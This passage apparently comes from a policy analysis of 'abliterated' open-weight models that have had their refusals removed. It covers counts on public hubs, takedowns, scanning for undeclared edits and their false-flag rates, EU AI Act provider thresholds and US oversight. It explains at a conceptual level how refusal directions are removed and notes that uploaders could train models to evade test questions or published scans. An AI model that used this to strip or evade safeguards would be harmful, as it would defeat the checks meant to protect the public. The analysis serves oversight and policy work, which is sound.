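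An audit can claim the most about derivatives when a safeguard works by leaving knowledge out of the model. WYSU reports early research in which filtering material about biological weapons from the training data reduced how often a model gave harmful information. Removing a refusal direction can't supply facts that the model never learned. Someone could still add them by fine-tuning, but would first have to find the material. The filtering may also make the model less useful for some legitimate work in medicine and research.

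A test of an edited version separates the two kinds of safeguard. Refusals disappear in it, and missing knowledge stays missing.

### Modified models on public hubs

Published counts of modified models differ because they cover different sets of models. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". The search terms also included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models with ordinary safeguards. 10a Labs searched later, used a language model to sort the results, and discarded about 30% as false matches. Most of the 12,360 repositories it kept were compressed copies of other people's edits. WYSU reports over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July.

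All of these counts miss edits that the uploader didn't declare.

Use is much more concentrated than supply. In Sokhansanj's data, the 20 most popular providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. However, download counts don't measure the number of users, because one person may download the same file many times and another may get it from a friend.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether the policy covers abliterated models, since a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for any of those things. In early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other models on the site, including another abliterated GLM-5.3, and that other accounts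 were openly marketing models for attacks. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed that model and left the others.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but thinks that giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed is a different matter. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, worries less about the information than about the tone. Some abliterated models cheerfully encourage a user who presents a plan for a bomb, which could push an isolated person further. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

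Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, replies that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann also objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask, and argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful. Among the critics, Woodward agrees that security professionals can use such models to investigate vulnerabilities, and Hunter says that police could use them to simulate attacks. Andrew Arditi, whose work with colleagues made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn", and favours a middle course in which people can customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

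The two sides are partly talking about different models. Weidmann's defence fits a general-purpose model that has lost its refusals, but much less so a model whose uploader advertises that it has produced working ransomware. The existing policy already seems to prohibit that.

Takedowns have limited effect. According to 10a Labs, other people repackage each uncensored original 2.4 times on average, so removing the original leaves the copies in place. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, which suggests that a hub would achieve more by acting against those accounts than by pursuing more than a thousand separate editors. One of the three, which had 936 models, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that copies of that account's models remain elsewhere, but does not say how many of the models survived.

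### What a hub-wide scan would flag

A hub could also scan uploads for undeclared edits. Suppose it receives 1,000 uploads and someone has secretly removed refusal from 10 of them. At Hurtado's rates for unfamiliar model families, a scan would correctly flag 9 of the 10. It would also wrongly flag about 109 of the other 990, or 11%. Only 9 of the 118 flags, or about one in 13, would be correct.

The result depends heavily on how common the edits are:

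| Edited uploads per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 109 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 300 | 270 | 77 | 78% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for unlabelled uploads. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3% to 22%, so the first row could include from 30 to 218 false flags.

In the first row, a hub that automatically deleted every flagged model would delete twelve honest uploads for each dishonest one. Hurtado recommends treating a flag as a reason for review. The scan is useful for that purpose because it cuts 1,000 files to 118 and leaves only one edited model among the 882 that pass.

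A hub could review each flagged model by asking it a set of harmful questions. It could instead ask all 1,000 models and skip the scan, which needs a trustworthy reference for every upload. Hurtado's own labels came from asking such questions. Messenger answers, fairly, that an uploader can train a model to refuse well-known test questions and comply with others. But an uploader can also train a model against a published scan. A hub would do best to use both methods and keep its questions private.

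### Who is responsible for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and someone who modifies a model can become its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, quoted by PYMNTS, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

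A closed-form edit uses far less compute than this threshold. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token, which for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens is about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Removing one direction takes about four operations per edited weight, or at most 3.2 × 10¹⁰. Even if the editor first runs 100,000 tokens of text through the model to find the direction, the total is about 1.6 × 10¹⁵, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Most fine-tuning also falls far below it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

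The rule of thumb uses the size of a change to judge its effect, which is the same mistake as in the first argument's third premise. It is only an indication, though. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes significant change as the core test, and according to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission will assess it case by case. One could therefore argue that removing the refusals of a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however small the edit. But the risk arguably existed as soon as the developer published weights that anyone could edit. The guidelines don't settle this, and the answer may well differ between a small chat model and a model like GLM-5.3.

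Even a modifier who counts as a provider has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). If the original developer changes its own model after release, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the developer's existing duties continue to apply. The same edit can therefore fall under the Act when the developer makes it but not when someone else does. The guidelines include a section on their own review and update, so a later version may change the one-third figure.

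Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office is unlikely to send one to an anonymous hobbyist who doesn't count as a provider.

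An executive order of 2 June 2026 told US federal agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also told them to develop classified tests of cyber ability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", according to CTC Sentinel (2026). 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that the framework does not cover open-source models and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Derivatives of open models also seem to fall outside the framework.

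CAISI tests open-weight models, but the assessments it has published for Z.ai's models came after the weights were public. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July. It rated the model's safeguards as mixed and found that they allowed the model to help with developing exploits.

These assessments describe the model that the developer released, but other companies can sell modified versions of it. At the end of August 2026, a start-up named Abliteration launched a commercial model made from GLM-5.3 by orthogonalisation. The company advertises the model for offensive security work and says that it still blocks some content, such as text about child sexual abuse. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that an American company was commercialising dangerous capabilities without any oversight.
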